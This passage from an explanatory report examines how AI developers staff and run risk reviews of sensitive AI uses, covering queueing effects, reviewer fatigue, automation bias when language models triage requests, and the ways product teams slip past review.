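The second and fourth rows are differences between rounded totals, so they could be off by several dozen cases. Microsoft also counted "reviews" in 2021 but "submissions" later, and the two may differ slightly. Even so, the yearly load has clearly more than tripled.

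The cases have probably become harder too. Nearly 70% of those in 2023 involved generative AI. For 2024, Microsoft put the share at 77% and described its cases as "fact-intensive", with each needing its own guidance. One of them was Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. In response to the sensitive use reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and made a radiologist sign off every draft before it enters a patient's record. The first limited release covered 40,000 reports by more than 100 radiologists. A case like that presumably takes much more of a team's year than the 1/450 it would get if time were split evenly.

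Microsoft does not say how many of the latest 450 cases are also among that year's nearly 2,500 generative AI releases, so the combined load could be from about 2,500 to 2,950 requests.

Meta conducts even more, "tens of thousands" of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to Protti in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*. These cover privacy, safety, security and legal requirements across Meta's products, so the figure isn't comparable with Microsoft's sensitive uses. Even 20,000 a year would be nearly 400 a week, and Meta now has AI do much of the first pass.

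Waiting times are a better sign of how busy reviewers are than counts like these, which don't account for the number of reviewers or the hours each case takes. Before Anthropic introduced tiers in its program for security testers, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gave a target of two business days for a decision. When the tiers arrived in October 2026, Anthropic set a target of seven business days for all of them. It now aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and applications for Red Team Access in two weeks, though the latter "are currently taking longer because of high demand." Specialized Access has no target. A firm that wants to use its access to serve clients can expect to wait about another week.

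Volume explains only part of this. Someone now has to check the extra evidence that Red Team applicants submit, and Anthropic attributes only the delay beyond two weeks to demand. The separate targets also seem sensible, because a hospital that wants to analyse malware no longer shares a target with a firm that wants to write exploits.

The current targets are for "a decision or a request for more information", so a reviewer can meet one by sending a question. Anyone judging a review process by its speed should therefore measure the time to the final decision. They should also count repeat applications. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, so a good application refused in haste can come back the following week.

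### Why queues grow suddenly

Suppose a team can finish an average of 10 cases a week. In the simplest queue model, cases arrive at random, the time each one takes also varies at random, and the team works through them in order. If *a* cases arrive in an average week and the team can finish *m*, the average time from submission to decision, in weeks, is

**1 / (*m* − *a*)**

Multiplying this time by the number of arrivals gives the average number of open cases.

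| Arrivals per week | Share of capacity used | Average wait plus review | Average open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.8 | 98% | 5 weeks | 49 |

For a team that can review 10 cases a week, going from 8 arrivals a week to 9 adds half a week to the wait. Going from 9.5 to 9.8, which is only three more cases every ten weeks, adds three weeks, because the team can't save free hours from a quiet week for a busy one. A team with plenty of spare capacity clears the backlog from a busy week quickly, but a team with almost none is still catching up when the next busy week comes. If arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog keeps growing, by about 50 cases a year at 11 arrivals a week.

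The model is crude, since real teams can take urgent cases first and some requesters give up. The figures are also long-run averages. A queue that starts empty takes months to approach its average at 9 arrivals a week and years at 9.8, so a manager who checks after one quarter may see nothing wrong. But in any such queue the delay depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals, which narrows when arrivals rise or capacity falls. If a team with 9 arrivals a week loses 5% of its capacity because somebody leaves, its average time doubles from one week to two.

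In the running example, the strict threshold flags 450 requests a year, or about 8.7 a week. A team that can review 10 a week would decide each one in five days on average. The looser threshold flags nearly 16 a week, which would leave the same team with almost 300 requests waiting after a year.

Reviewers in that position have a strong reason to hurry. At 9.8 arrivals a week, shortening each review by a sixth raises capacity from 10 cases a week to 12 and cuts the average turnaround from five weeks to less than half a week. Requesters notice the faster turnaround at once, while any problem the reviewers missed may take years to appear.

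Reviewers can usually finish a case fastest by passing it, which may take one sentence. To refuse a request or attach conditions, they have to write down reasons, argue with the requester and perhaps check later that the team complied. At the strict threshold, four out of five flagged requests don't need the review anyway, so a reviewer who passes a doubtful case will usually be right. Under these conditions, standards can slip even when reviewers are diligent and honest.

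### Too many alerts

The studies below examine whether a heavy load also makes people notice less. They observed doctors, people searching images, judges and banks. None of them were reviewing AI requests, and most made decisions in seconds or minutes, so the studies are better evidence about what can go wrong than about how often it will.

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that medical software gives them about things such as drug interactions and overdue vaccinations. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed nearly 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder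 per visit, and by another 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. If that holds for AI review, irrelevant material within each case may impair review more than the number of cases does. Ancker and colleagues also found no sign that clinicians grew tired of a new reminder over time. However, they could follow only six new reminders, and they cite an earlier study in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

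The study compared clinicians and did not change anyone's alerts, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Dismissing a reminder is also often correct, especially when the clinician has already seen it several times. Still, the study suggests a practical lesson for developers. If a product returns for review at every monthly release with the same 17-page form, reviewers will probably stop reading it. They would be more likely to read a page that lists only what has changed since the last review.

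Asking reviewers whether they feel overloaded may not reveal the problem. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some hospital staff reported less fatigue from useless alerts. One said that staff felt no fatigue because they did not rely on the alerts.

### Rare problems

People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. In the first experiment on this effect, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

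Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They separated misses caused by being unable to tell a target from its surroundings from those caused by wanting more evidence before reporting one. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people wanted rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but their ability to tell targets from their surroundings did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the biggest effects and Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

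A reviewer affected in this way would still notice a worrying sentence in a request but would be more inclined to let it go, so more training in recognising problems might not help much. The developer would do better to write down in advance which findings a reviewer must always raise, such as a data source the requester left off the form.

The shift was larger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right. Most images contained no target, so the feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI requests seldom get immediate feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. They do get complaints about false alarms, however. In an experiment on mammograms that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated misses made people more willing to report a target. Constant complaints about false alarms could plausibly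 make reviewers less willing to flag a request.

Requests that need escalated review are also less rare among flagged requests than most of the targets in these studies. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Of every 1,000 flagged requests, 200 need escalated review at the strict threshold and about 120 at the looser one. Moving between those two rates probably has a modest effect. But a particular problem, such as an agent that can read files its user can't, might occur only a few times a year.

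Reviewers should remember this when they make human oversight a condition of approval, because they are giving someone else the same kind of job. By the end of Smart Impression's public preview, radiologists were accepting half of its drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with minor edits or none. Those rates are reassuring about the drafts, but they also mean that radiologists will spend much of their time confirming text that is already right, and people doing that become readier to accept the next draft.

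### Long hours

The evidence that people get worse simply by working for a long time is weaker than many assume. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used data from an English trial in which 360 experts examined the mammograms of more than a million women. The experts' rate of finding cancer did not fall during a run of 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Most of the women they stopped calling back did not have cancer, so overall accuracy improved.

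The study is more persuasive than a laboratory test because it observed working experts with real patients. But the experts chose when to read and when to rest, so we can't tell from the data what would have happened under an imposed schedule. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 610,000 women in which cancer detection did fall, by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. They suggest that experts in both countries became more reluctant to call women back, and that this led to more missed cancers in Norway because the experts there were working at a different threshold.

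For a review team, long days may matter less than who sets the pace of work. A reviewer with 49 open cases and a launch on Friday has little control over that pace.

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a much more famous and much more disputed study of tired decision-makers, examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight judges in Israel. Favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without a lawyer usually came last and were less likely to succeed. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for representation. Favourable rulings take longer, and Andreas Glöckner later showed with simulations that judges could produce part of the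 drop merely by not starting a long case just before a break.

Tiredness or hunger alone seems unlikely to cut a judge's rate of favorable rulings from 65% to nearly zero, and a developer should not base its reviewers' working hours on this study. Even if the finding is right, it doesn't imply that tired reviewers refuse more requests. Refusing parole was the easy option for the judges because it left things as they were, whereas the easy option for somebody reviewing a product that is about to launch is generally to let it launch.

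### Reports that nobody can use

The people who escalate cases can also overload reviewers. Banks have to report suspicious transactions to the government, which can fine them if they don't. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts argued that excessive fines lead banks to report transactions they hardly suspect, until investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. His argument rests mainly on a mathematical model, though he found the available data consistent with it. He proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

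If a developer disciplines staff for every sensitive use they fail to escalate, but escalating takes no effort, a local reviewer such as a Microsoft Champion or an IBM Focal Point would do best to forward everything. The developer could require the reviewer to write two sentences on what worries them about the request. This would add a little effort without charging a fee, which would be odd inside a company, and the sentences would help whoever reads the case next.

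### When more escalation catches less

The reviewer detection rate is how often a reviewer finds the problem in a flagged request that has one. It was about 70% in the earlier calculation of review costs. Suppose a team with enough time reaches 90%.

At the strict threshold, triage flags 90 of the 100 requests that need escalated review, and reviewers find the problem in 90% of those, or 81. At the looser threshold, triage flags 97. If reviewers still find 90%, they catch about 87. If their detection rate falls below about 84% (81/97), they catch fewer problems than at the strict threshold, even though triage flags more requests. At 75%, they catch about 73.

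So a six-to-seven-point fall in the detection rate is enough to cancel the benefit. Whether the rate would fall that far depends largely on the time available for each review. If each review takes 20 hours, the strict threshold requires 9,000 hours a year. Dividing those hours among 817 requests leaves 11 hours for each.

Nobody has measured how detection in AI review depends on the hours spent, so this rough estimate assumes that a review finds the same fraction of the remaining problems each hour, and therefore finds more in the early hours than in the late ones. If a review finds 90% of the problems in 20 hours, it finds a fraction 1 − 0.1^(*t*/20) of them in *t* hours. The table applies this formula to both thresholds, and to the strict threshold with the improved questions that removed a third of its false alarms.

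| Same 9,000 hours | Flagged | Hours per review | Reviewer detection rate | Problems caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 450 | 20 | 90% | 81 |
| Looser threshold | 817 | 11 | 72% | 70 |
| Strict threshold, better questions | 330 | 27 | 96% | 86 |

On these assumptions, a team that can't grow should improve its questions and leave the threshold alone. The looser threshold would match the strict one only if each review got nearly 16 hours, which would require about 42% more hours in total. A developer that wants to escalate more requests should first budget for the reviewers.

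The exact figures depend on the invented curve. If reviewers find most problems in the first few hours, cutting reviews to 11 hours would do little harm, and the looser threshold could be the better choice. A developer can test this by recording when in a review each serious problem is found.

### Caps and spare capacity

A cap on how many open cases one reviewer may have protects the time each case gets, but the developer has to decide what happens to requests above the cap. If they proceed automatically after a deadline, overload leads directly to misses. Making them wait is much safer, and managers will at least learn from requesters' complaints that the team is too small.

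To keep the average time at half a week, the team in the queue example can accept only 8 cases a week, although it could finish 10. Reviewers can use the spare time for work they can drop when cases arrive, such as writing up precedents or rechecking old approvals. If the queue still exceeds, say, two weeks' work, somebody senior should either add reviewers or openly raise the threshold and record which requests will go unreviewed. Otherwise reviewers will skim cases, which in effect raises the threshold.

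Limiting hours has less support. Airports commonly make baggage screeners take a break every 20 to 30 minutes, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study in which screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected just as many simulated threats. They recommend that breast screening experts also choose the length of their sessions.

### Precedents and rotation

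Precedents reduce the load most directly. Suppose they allow a team to settle a third of its 450 flagged requests in 4 hours each, where a full review takes 20. The team saves 2,400 hours and can spend 28 hours on each of the other 300. Precedents also spare reviewers some of the repetition that seems to have made clinicians less responsive to their reminders. But the saving depends on comparing each request with the earlier case, and a hurried reviewer may skip that step.

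The case for rotating reviewers is less clear. In the English data, experts who had just had a long break called back more women and took more time over each, but they were no better at finding cancer. The data came from a trial of a related idea. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* explains that two experts read each woman's mammograms, normally in the same order, so both might be tired when they reached the same case. In the trial, the second expert read them in a different order. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that this had no effect in short work sessions.

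Rotation also has a drawback in AI review that it doesn't have in mammography. A reviewer who has followed an agent through three releases knows what it could do last year and will notice a new permission. Giving that reviewer a mix of quick and difficult cases is probably better than moving them to an unfamiliar product.

### Second readers

Two reviewers who each independently find 75% of problems should together find 94%. In practice they will find fewer, because people tend to miss the same things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which a second searcher brought almost no benefit for rare targets.

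*Errors in visual search* offers a likely explanation. When targets were clearly visible, misses were almost entirely random, so another look had a good chance of finding them. When targets were hard to see, people were more likely to miss the same ones again. Suppose that 10 of the 25 problems a reviewer misses in every 100 are lapses, and that nobody with the same training would recognise the other 15. A second reviewer with that training raises the number found from 75 to only 84. One with a different background would also recognise some of the 15. An engineer may not know that a shift-planning tool can break employment law, and a lawyer may not realise that the tool can read the whole staff database.

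Giving every case a full second review would double the 9,000 hours. A developer could reserve second reviews for the most serious uses and for requests that score close to a boundary. It could also have the second reviewer reach a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's.

### Planted test cases

A developer can also slip in test cases with a known problem and see whether reviewers find it. Airport security does this routinely with simulated threats. The tests might also keep reviewers alert by making problems less rare, but the evidence is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues inserted bursts of 40 images, half of them with targets, into long runs in which only 2% of images had one, and told participants how they had done on the bursts. Participants missed fewer of the rare targets but raised more false alarms. According to Chen and Howe, later studies with baggage screeners and with specialists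 who examine cells for cervical cancer found that bursts also improved people's ability to tell targets from non-targets.

Chen and Howe compared planted cases with second readers at the same total workload. In two small laboratory experiments, they had only one reader view each image and used the time saved to show extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. In the second experiment, which used imitation tumours, participants reported more real targets but also raised more false alarms. Neither experiment gave convincing evidence that participants were better at telling images with targets from those without, and Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

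For AI review, planted cases are more useful as a way to measure the reviewer detection rate. Which of the two thresholds to choose depends on whether that rate is above or below 84%, and few developers are likely to know theirs. The tests are harder to stage than in an airport, because a reviewer will want to question the team behind the request. An old case that still contains its serious problem, with the names changed, would work for testing how reviewers read the file, before they contact anyone. Reviewers should know that such cases exist, as Chen and Howe's participants did.

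The measurement will be rough. If reviewers find the problem in 36 of 40 planted cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%, so the test wouldn't show whether it is above or below 84%. At 20 hours each, those 40 cases would also take 800 of the team's 9,000 hours. A developer could limit each test to the first few hours of a review and combine the results over several years, as long as the workload and the kinds of case stay roughly the same.

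## Using AI for the first pass

Developers can also save reviewers' time by giving part of the work to a language model. Meta has done this on a large scale. The press obtained some of Meta's internal documents, so outsiders can compare the company's plans with its later announcements.

### Meta's automated risk review

For years, Meta's staff assessed nearly every new feature before launch for risks such as privacy violations, harm to minors and the spread of false content. According to WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, an NPR report from May 2025 based on internal documents, the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risk areas and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team would confirm that it had met the requirements.

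Risk assessors at Meta previously had to approve every update before it went out. Under the new system, people would still review some projects, such as those that involved new risks or whose teams wanted more feedback. But human review would no longer be the default, and product teams would decide when to ask for it. Privacy teams might also lose authority over launch delays, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*.

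Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Many of its reviews are probably routine. However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. This doesn't necessarily contradict the company's reply, since some changes in these areas are probably low-risk, such as moving a button in a teenager's account settings. But Meta was proposing to automate much of the judgement that separates those changes from riskier ones, such as changing who can message the teenager.

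Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. A former executive expected the company to prevent fewer harms before launch. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more positive and thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, with people checking it. Krieger also saw room for some automation, so the two disagreed mainly about how much to use.

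The privacy group EPIC goes further, arguing in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on who will use a product and who will be affected. This is partly an objection to the questionnaire, since a human reviewer who saw only the same answers would also lack that context, though a human can call the team and ask for it.

According to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*, Meta policy executive Rob Sherman described a more modest tool in June 2025, writing that it flags a product's legal and policy requirements but does not make decisions about risk. That is hard to reconcile with an "instant decision". If the tool omits a requirement and nobody else looks at the project, the effect is the same as deciding that the requirement doesn't apply.

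In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, the executive in charge, said the company no longer needed "as many roles in some areas". The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports that AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and that people would still review high or novel risks. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, so ordinary software and better organisation may explain some of the cuts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026) reports further layoffs starting in May 2026, but these were company-wide and so are weak evidence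 about risk review.

By March 2026, Meta was presenting the change as help for its experts. Protti wrote that AI pre-fills documents, scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code, and in most cases does a "first pass" that experts double-check. Manual processes were to be "the fallback — not the default".

Meta's public description of its reviews has changed too. An older version of its *Privacy Progress Update* said that a team of privacy experts from different fields evaluated each project, with disagreements going as high as the chief executive. The newer version emphasises hundreds of reusable requirements. If these don't cover a new product, senior experts decide the critical questions, and their decisions become requirements for later products.

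The newer page gives an average of 1,800 reviews a month. If Meta cleared 90% of them automatically and 1 in 200 of those decisions was wrong, it would make about eight mistakes a month. Protti says the program finds problems faster and more accurately, but doesn't give an error rate or say how often auditors overturn automated decisions.

Meta also has outside supervision that most developers lack. Its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, requires independent audits every other year until 2039. A developer that copied the automation without such audits would be copying only part of Meta's system.

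### Four jobs for a model

"Automated review" can mean several different things, and it matters which of them a developer has in mind. A model can do four jobs:

| Job | Example of a mistake | Who sees the request afterwards | How the mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the form | Answers that a tool does not affect hiring, when it does | The requester, then triage | Someone compares the answer with the design documents |
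| Suggest a category | Labels a CV screener as routine | A triage employee | The employee disagrees, or a colleague sorts the request without seeing the label |
| Decide that no review is needed | Clears the CV screener | Nobody | A random check, a complaint or actual harm |
| Advise the reviewer | Leaves a data source out of its summary | The reviewer | The reviewer reads the original file |

The AI takes people out of a case only when it decides that no review is needed. In its other jobs, a person still sees the request and could notice a mistake.

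Staff will notice the model's false alarms more than its misses, so they may ask for it to flag fewer requests when it is already missing too many that need review.

Two steps that each look harmless can together clear a request automatically. Suppose a model fills in the home insurer's form and answers "no" to the question about gathering information without people's agreement, because the fraud team's plan is in a document the model wasn't given. The product manager, who doesn't know about the plan, confirms the answer. If a fixed rule then clears the request, it goes through without a reviewer seeing it, even though the model's official role was only to fill in the form. Microsoft's rule-based routing carries a similar risk, but people can at least read a fixed rule and predict what it will do.

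Meta's October 2025 arrangement is automatic clearance, because people audit low-risk decisions later. Protti doesn't specify whether experts check every case from the March 2026 "first pass" before launch, which would mean the AI is only making suggestions, or check a sample afterwards, which would mean it is clearing the rest.

### How accurately models sort uses by risk

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested a model on a task close to triage. They used one language model to write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit one of four risk levels under the EU AI Act. A second, fairly small model, Mistral Small 3.2, then looked up relevant articles of the Act and assigned each system to a level. "Limited" risk mainly means duties to be open about the use of AI, and "minimal" risk covers systems outside the other three levels.

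| Intended level | Descriptions | Share the model recognised | Share of the model's labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The model overestimated the risk of most minimal-risk systems. It labelled only 29 of the 99 correctly and seems to have labelled most of the others limited-risk. But when it did label a system minimal-risk, it was wrong only about one time in 30.

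Whether the model can safely clear requests depends on which labels a developer acts on. If the developer automatically cleared only the systems the model labelled minimal-risk, it would clear about 30 of the 339 and make one mistake. If it also cleared those labelled limited, it would clear about 175, but could let through as many as 18 of the 156 prohibited and high-risk systems. The actual number would be lower if the model sometimes confused prohibited systems with high-risk ones, since the developer would still escalate both.

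These figures probably overstate how well the model would do on real requests. One test description refers to a "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers to buy high-margin products without their conscious awareness, but a real requester would be more likely to call it "personalised in-store audio". Some of the categorisations are also debatable. Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that a system described as manipulating social media to influence voters, which counts as high-risk in their data, could arguably be prohibited. They present the test as a deliberately simple demonstration of their data.

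Today's best models are far stronger than the one tested and would very likely do better. But even they can't use a fact the requester left out unless they can search the project's files or ask questions.

The categories also change. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tests AI assistants on the Act as it stood on May 1, 2026, so it leaves out the amendments that took effect on July 27, including a ban on "nudifier" systems, which create fake nude images of people. A model could get a perfect score on this test and still approve a nudifier. One of the harder sample questions is about a contractor that licenses a system, trains it further on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. The model has to work out whether the contractor has legally become the system's provider, as well as whether the use is high-risk. A two-sentence description of the product might not mention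 the branding.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) covers a later stage, in which models judge whether high-risk systems meet the EU AI Act's requirements on matters such as record keeping and human oversight. A good score would be a reason to let a model advise reviewers, but it wouldn't show that the model can tell which requests need a reviewer.

### Whether people correct a wrong suggestion

The model's accuracy matters less if a person checks its work and corrects its mistakes. But reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss something because the tool didn't flag it. Omissions are probably the greater danger in AI review, because a reviewer can check a false statement in a summary against the file but has nothing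 to check when the summary leaves something out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Many review tools would create this difference in effort. If an employee can accept "routine" with one click but must write a paragraph to change it, the developer should expect more wrong labels to go uncorrected. Asking for a one-sentence reason for either choice would remove most of the difference in effort.

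Expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice, but it doesn't fully protect them. *What's the Difference?* (2026) summarises medical studies in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept wrong AI advice, though a model's mistakes could also sway trained doctors who knew about AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which deals with pathologists, also links inexperience to over-reliance. Most requesters are not policy specialists, so asking them to confirm a form that AI has filled in is a weak check.

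A model can also strengthen a mistake that the reviewer has already made. *What's the Difference?* describes a study in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the error. A Champion who has already decided that a request is "just a chatbot" might react the same way when a model gives the same answer. Time pressure weakened the effect among the pathologists, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the wider evidence on time pressure as mixed. We therefore can't assume that overloaded reviewers are the most likely to copy a model.

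Asking the model to explain itself does not reliably prevent reviewers from over-relying on it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This suggests that a model reviewing requests should quote the sentence in the request that supports its conclusion, because a reviewer can check a quotation in seconds but would need much longer to check a page of reasoning.

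People also rely less on a wrong answer if they have to decide before seeing it. At the strict threshold, reviewers working alone found the problem in 81 of 90 flagged requests. Suppose a model finds it in 72. If the reviewers read the file first and then consult the model, they could find up to 88, as long as they and the model tend to miss different problems and they accept the model's correct additions. If they check only the problems the model identifies, they find 72, fewer than they found alone.

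*AI Consilium* also describes a more encouraging 2026 trial, in which AI improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. Diagnosis also differs from AI review because researchers can usually establish the right diagnosis, while sensible reviewers may disagree about whether a use is acceptable.

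### When automatic clearance is defensible

Developers can most easily defend automatic clearance for a narrow class of uses that they can define by facts. One such class might be tools that summarise staff meetings, send the notes only to staff addresses, and are switched off for interviews and disciplinary hearings. "Low-risk internal tools" would be a bad class because, like the intake question "Is this use high risk?", it depends on a judgement about risk.

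Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a similarly narrow approach, in which each classifier answers one question. The system classifies data rather than product launches. For example, it has to work out whether a field named "age" holds a person's age or a setting for how long to keep a file. Fixed rules settle about 85% of cases, and a language model handles the 15% that are new or ambiguous. A person must approve any new rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data.

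A developer could borrow the fixed rules for triage, but it should probably escalate the unusual cases to people, because an unfamiliar use of AI may raise a question that no policy has answered yet. An unfamiliar data field, by contrast, may just need a closer look at the code.

The developer also needs to know the model's error rate before it relies on the model. It can measure this by running the model in "shadow mode", as Meta does with new rules. The model sorts real requests, but people still make every decision, and the developer compares their decisions with the model's answers. People should not see those answers before deciding, or they may copy the model's mistakes and make it look more accurate than it is.

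The catch rate, the share of requests needing escalated review that the model flags, is the right figure to measure. Suppose a model clears 2,000 of the 2,500 requests in the running example, and 40 of those needed escalated review. The model is right about 98% of the requests it clears, but it misses 40 of the 100 that needed escalated review. The strict threshold missed 10. Meta's engineers also warn about this problem with rare categories, and they add rare and borderline examples to their test data rather than wait for them to turn up.

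Meta also hides any existing privacy label from the model so that it can't copy the answer. A triage team could similarly delete phrases such as "low-risk" from the requester's description before the model reads it.

Developers need to keep testing a model after launch. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) recommends continuing to check a model's labels against human judgement, because model updates, new kinds of content and policy changes can all affect them. People should therefore fully review a random sample of the requests that the model would clear. Doing this before those requests proceed will delay a few harmless projects, but reviewers can stop a bad one before it hurts anybody.

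The model should escalate a request when its classification is uncertain, but its stated confidence is not good evidence of certainty. It may be wrong far more than 5% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. Engineers at Meta compare such scores with human-reviewed labels to see how often the model is right at each level. They also remove one piece of evidence at a time and rerun the classification. If removing a single weak clue changes the answer, a person reviews the case. A developer could do this with requests by deleting a phrase such as "for internal use" and checking whether the model still clears the tool.

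To check quality, Meta gives the same evidence to three AI judges with different instructions and takes the majority answer. All three run on the same model, so they may miss the same things, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people from different fields.

Meta's engineers stop changing the classifier if its quality falls for two or more rounds in a row, and halt the process if the categories seem wrong. A developer that clears requests automatically needs similar rules for switching the model off, and enough trained staff to take over the reviews. If it let those staff go because the model had taken over their work, it will be under pressure to keep the model running even after finding that it misses too much.

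## How requesters avoid review, and what counters it

Most of the facts used in triage come from someone who wants a quick approval, whether a person, a fixed rule or a model does the triage. Managers judge product teams on launches, salespeople earn commission on deals, and a review delays both. In WYSU's report, Zvika Krieger described similar incentives at Meta, where some self-assessments had turned into box-checking.

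Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied the effect of such incentives in an experiment at a large bank, which moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The rate at which these officers made loans rose by 31%, the size of the loans by 15%, and the likelihood of default by 28%. The officers judged applications, so their closest counterpart at an AI developer is a local reviewer who shares the sales team's targets.

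### Shading, ignorance and silence

Some requesters shade their answers to make a use look safer than they know it to be. Others give wrong answers honestly, as the GovGPT team probably did, and some never submit a request. All three lead to misses, but the remedies differ. Clearer questions help honest teams but do little about dishonest ones, and penalties for false answers don't affect people who believe their answers are true. Neither remedy helps when nobody submits a request.

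It can be hard to tell whether a requester shaded an answer or didn't know the facts. The home insurer's product manager learned of the social media plan only by asking the fraud team. A hurried manager could have answered "no" without asking anyone, and that wouldn't quite have been a lie. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, uses the term "deliberate ignorance" for firms that avoid learning what might expose them to legal risk. Deliberate ignorance is harder when the intake form records who supplied each answer.

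Requests that nobody submits are the hardest to count. According to City & State (2026), a report by New York's state comptroller discusses how the city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully or just using more AI, and it doesn't show how many tools they left out.

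To find projects that were never submitted for review, a developer has to search records that exist for other reasons, such as suppliers' invoices, installed software and access keys for models. It can also have its launch system block any release without a request number. Engineers will resent needing a number to try out an idea for an afternoon, so the block should probably apply only when a system gets its first real users.

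### Common forms of avoidance

A request can look safer than it is without containing a single false sentence.

| Form | What triage staff see | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague purpose | "Improves the hiring experience" | Asking who will use the output, and for what |
| Splitting | Several small requests, none of which meets a trigger | Matching requests by customer, data and code |
| Decision tool described as assistance | "A person always decides" | Counting how often that person changes the result |
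| Tuned answers | A score just below the cut-off | Earlier versions of the form |
| Friendlier channel | A request sent to a unit that rarely escalates | Comparing escalation rates between units |
| Repeated application | A new request with slightly different answers | A link to the earlier refusal |

Suppose an employer asks for one tool that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares lists of skills with job descriptions, and a third that sorts a spreadsheet. Each looks like ordinary office software, but together they rank applicants. The employer may not have meant to avoid review, since engineers often split large projects to make them manageable. Staff who notice the connection should therefore ask the employer about it before alleging evasion.

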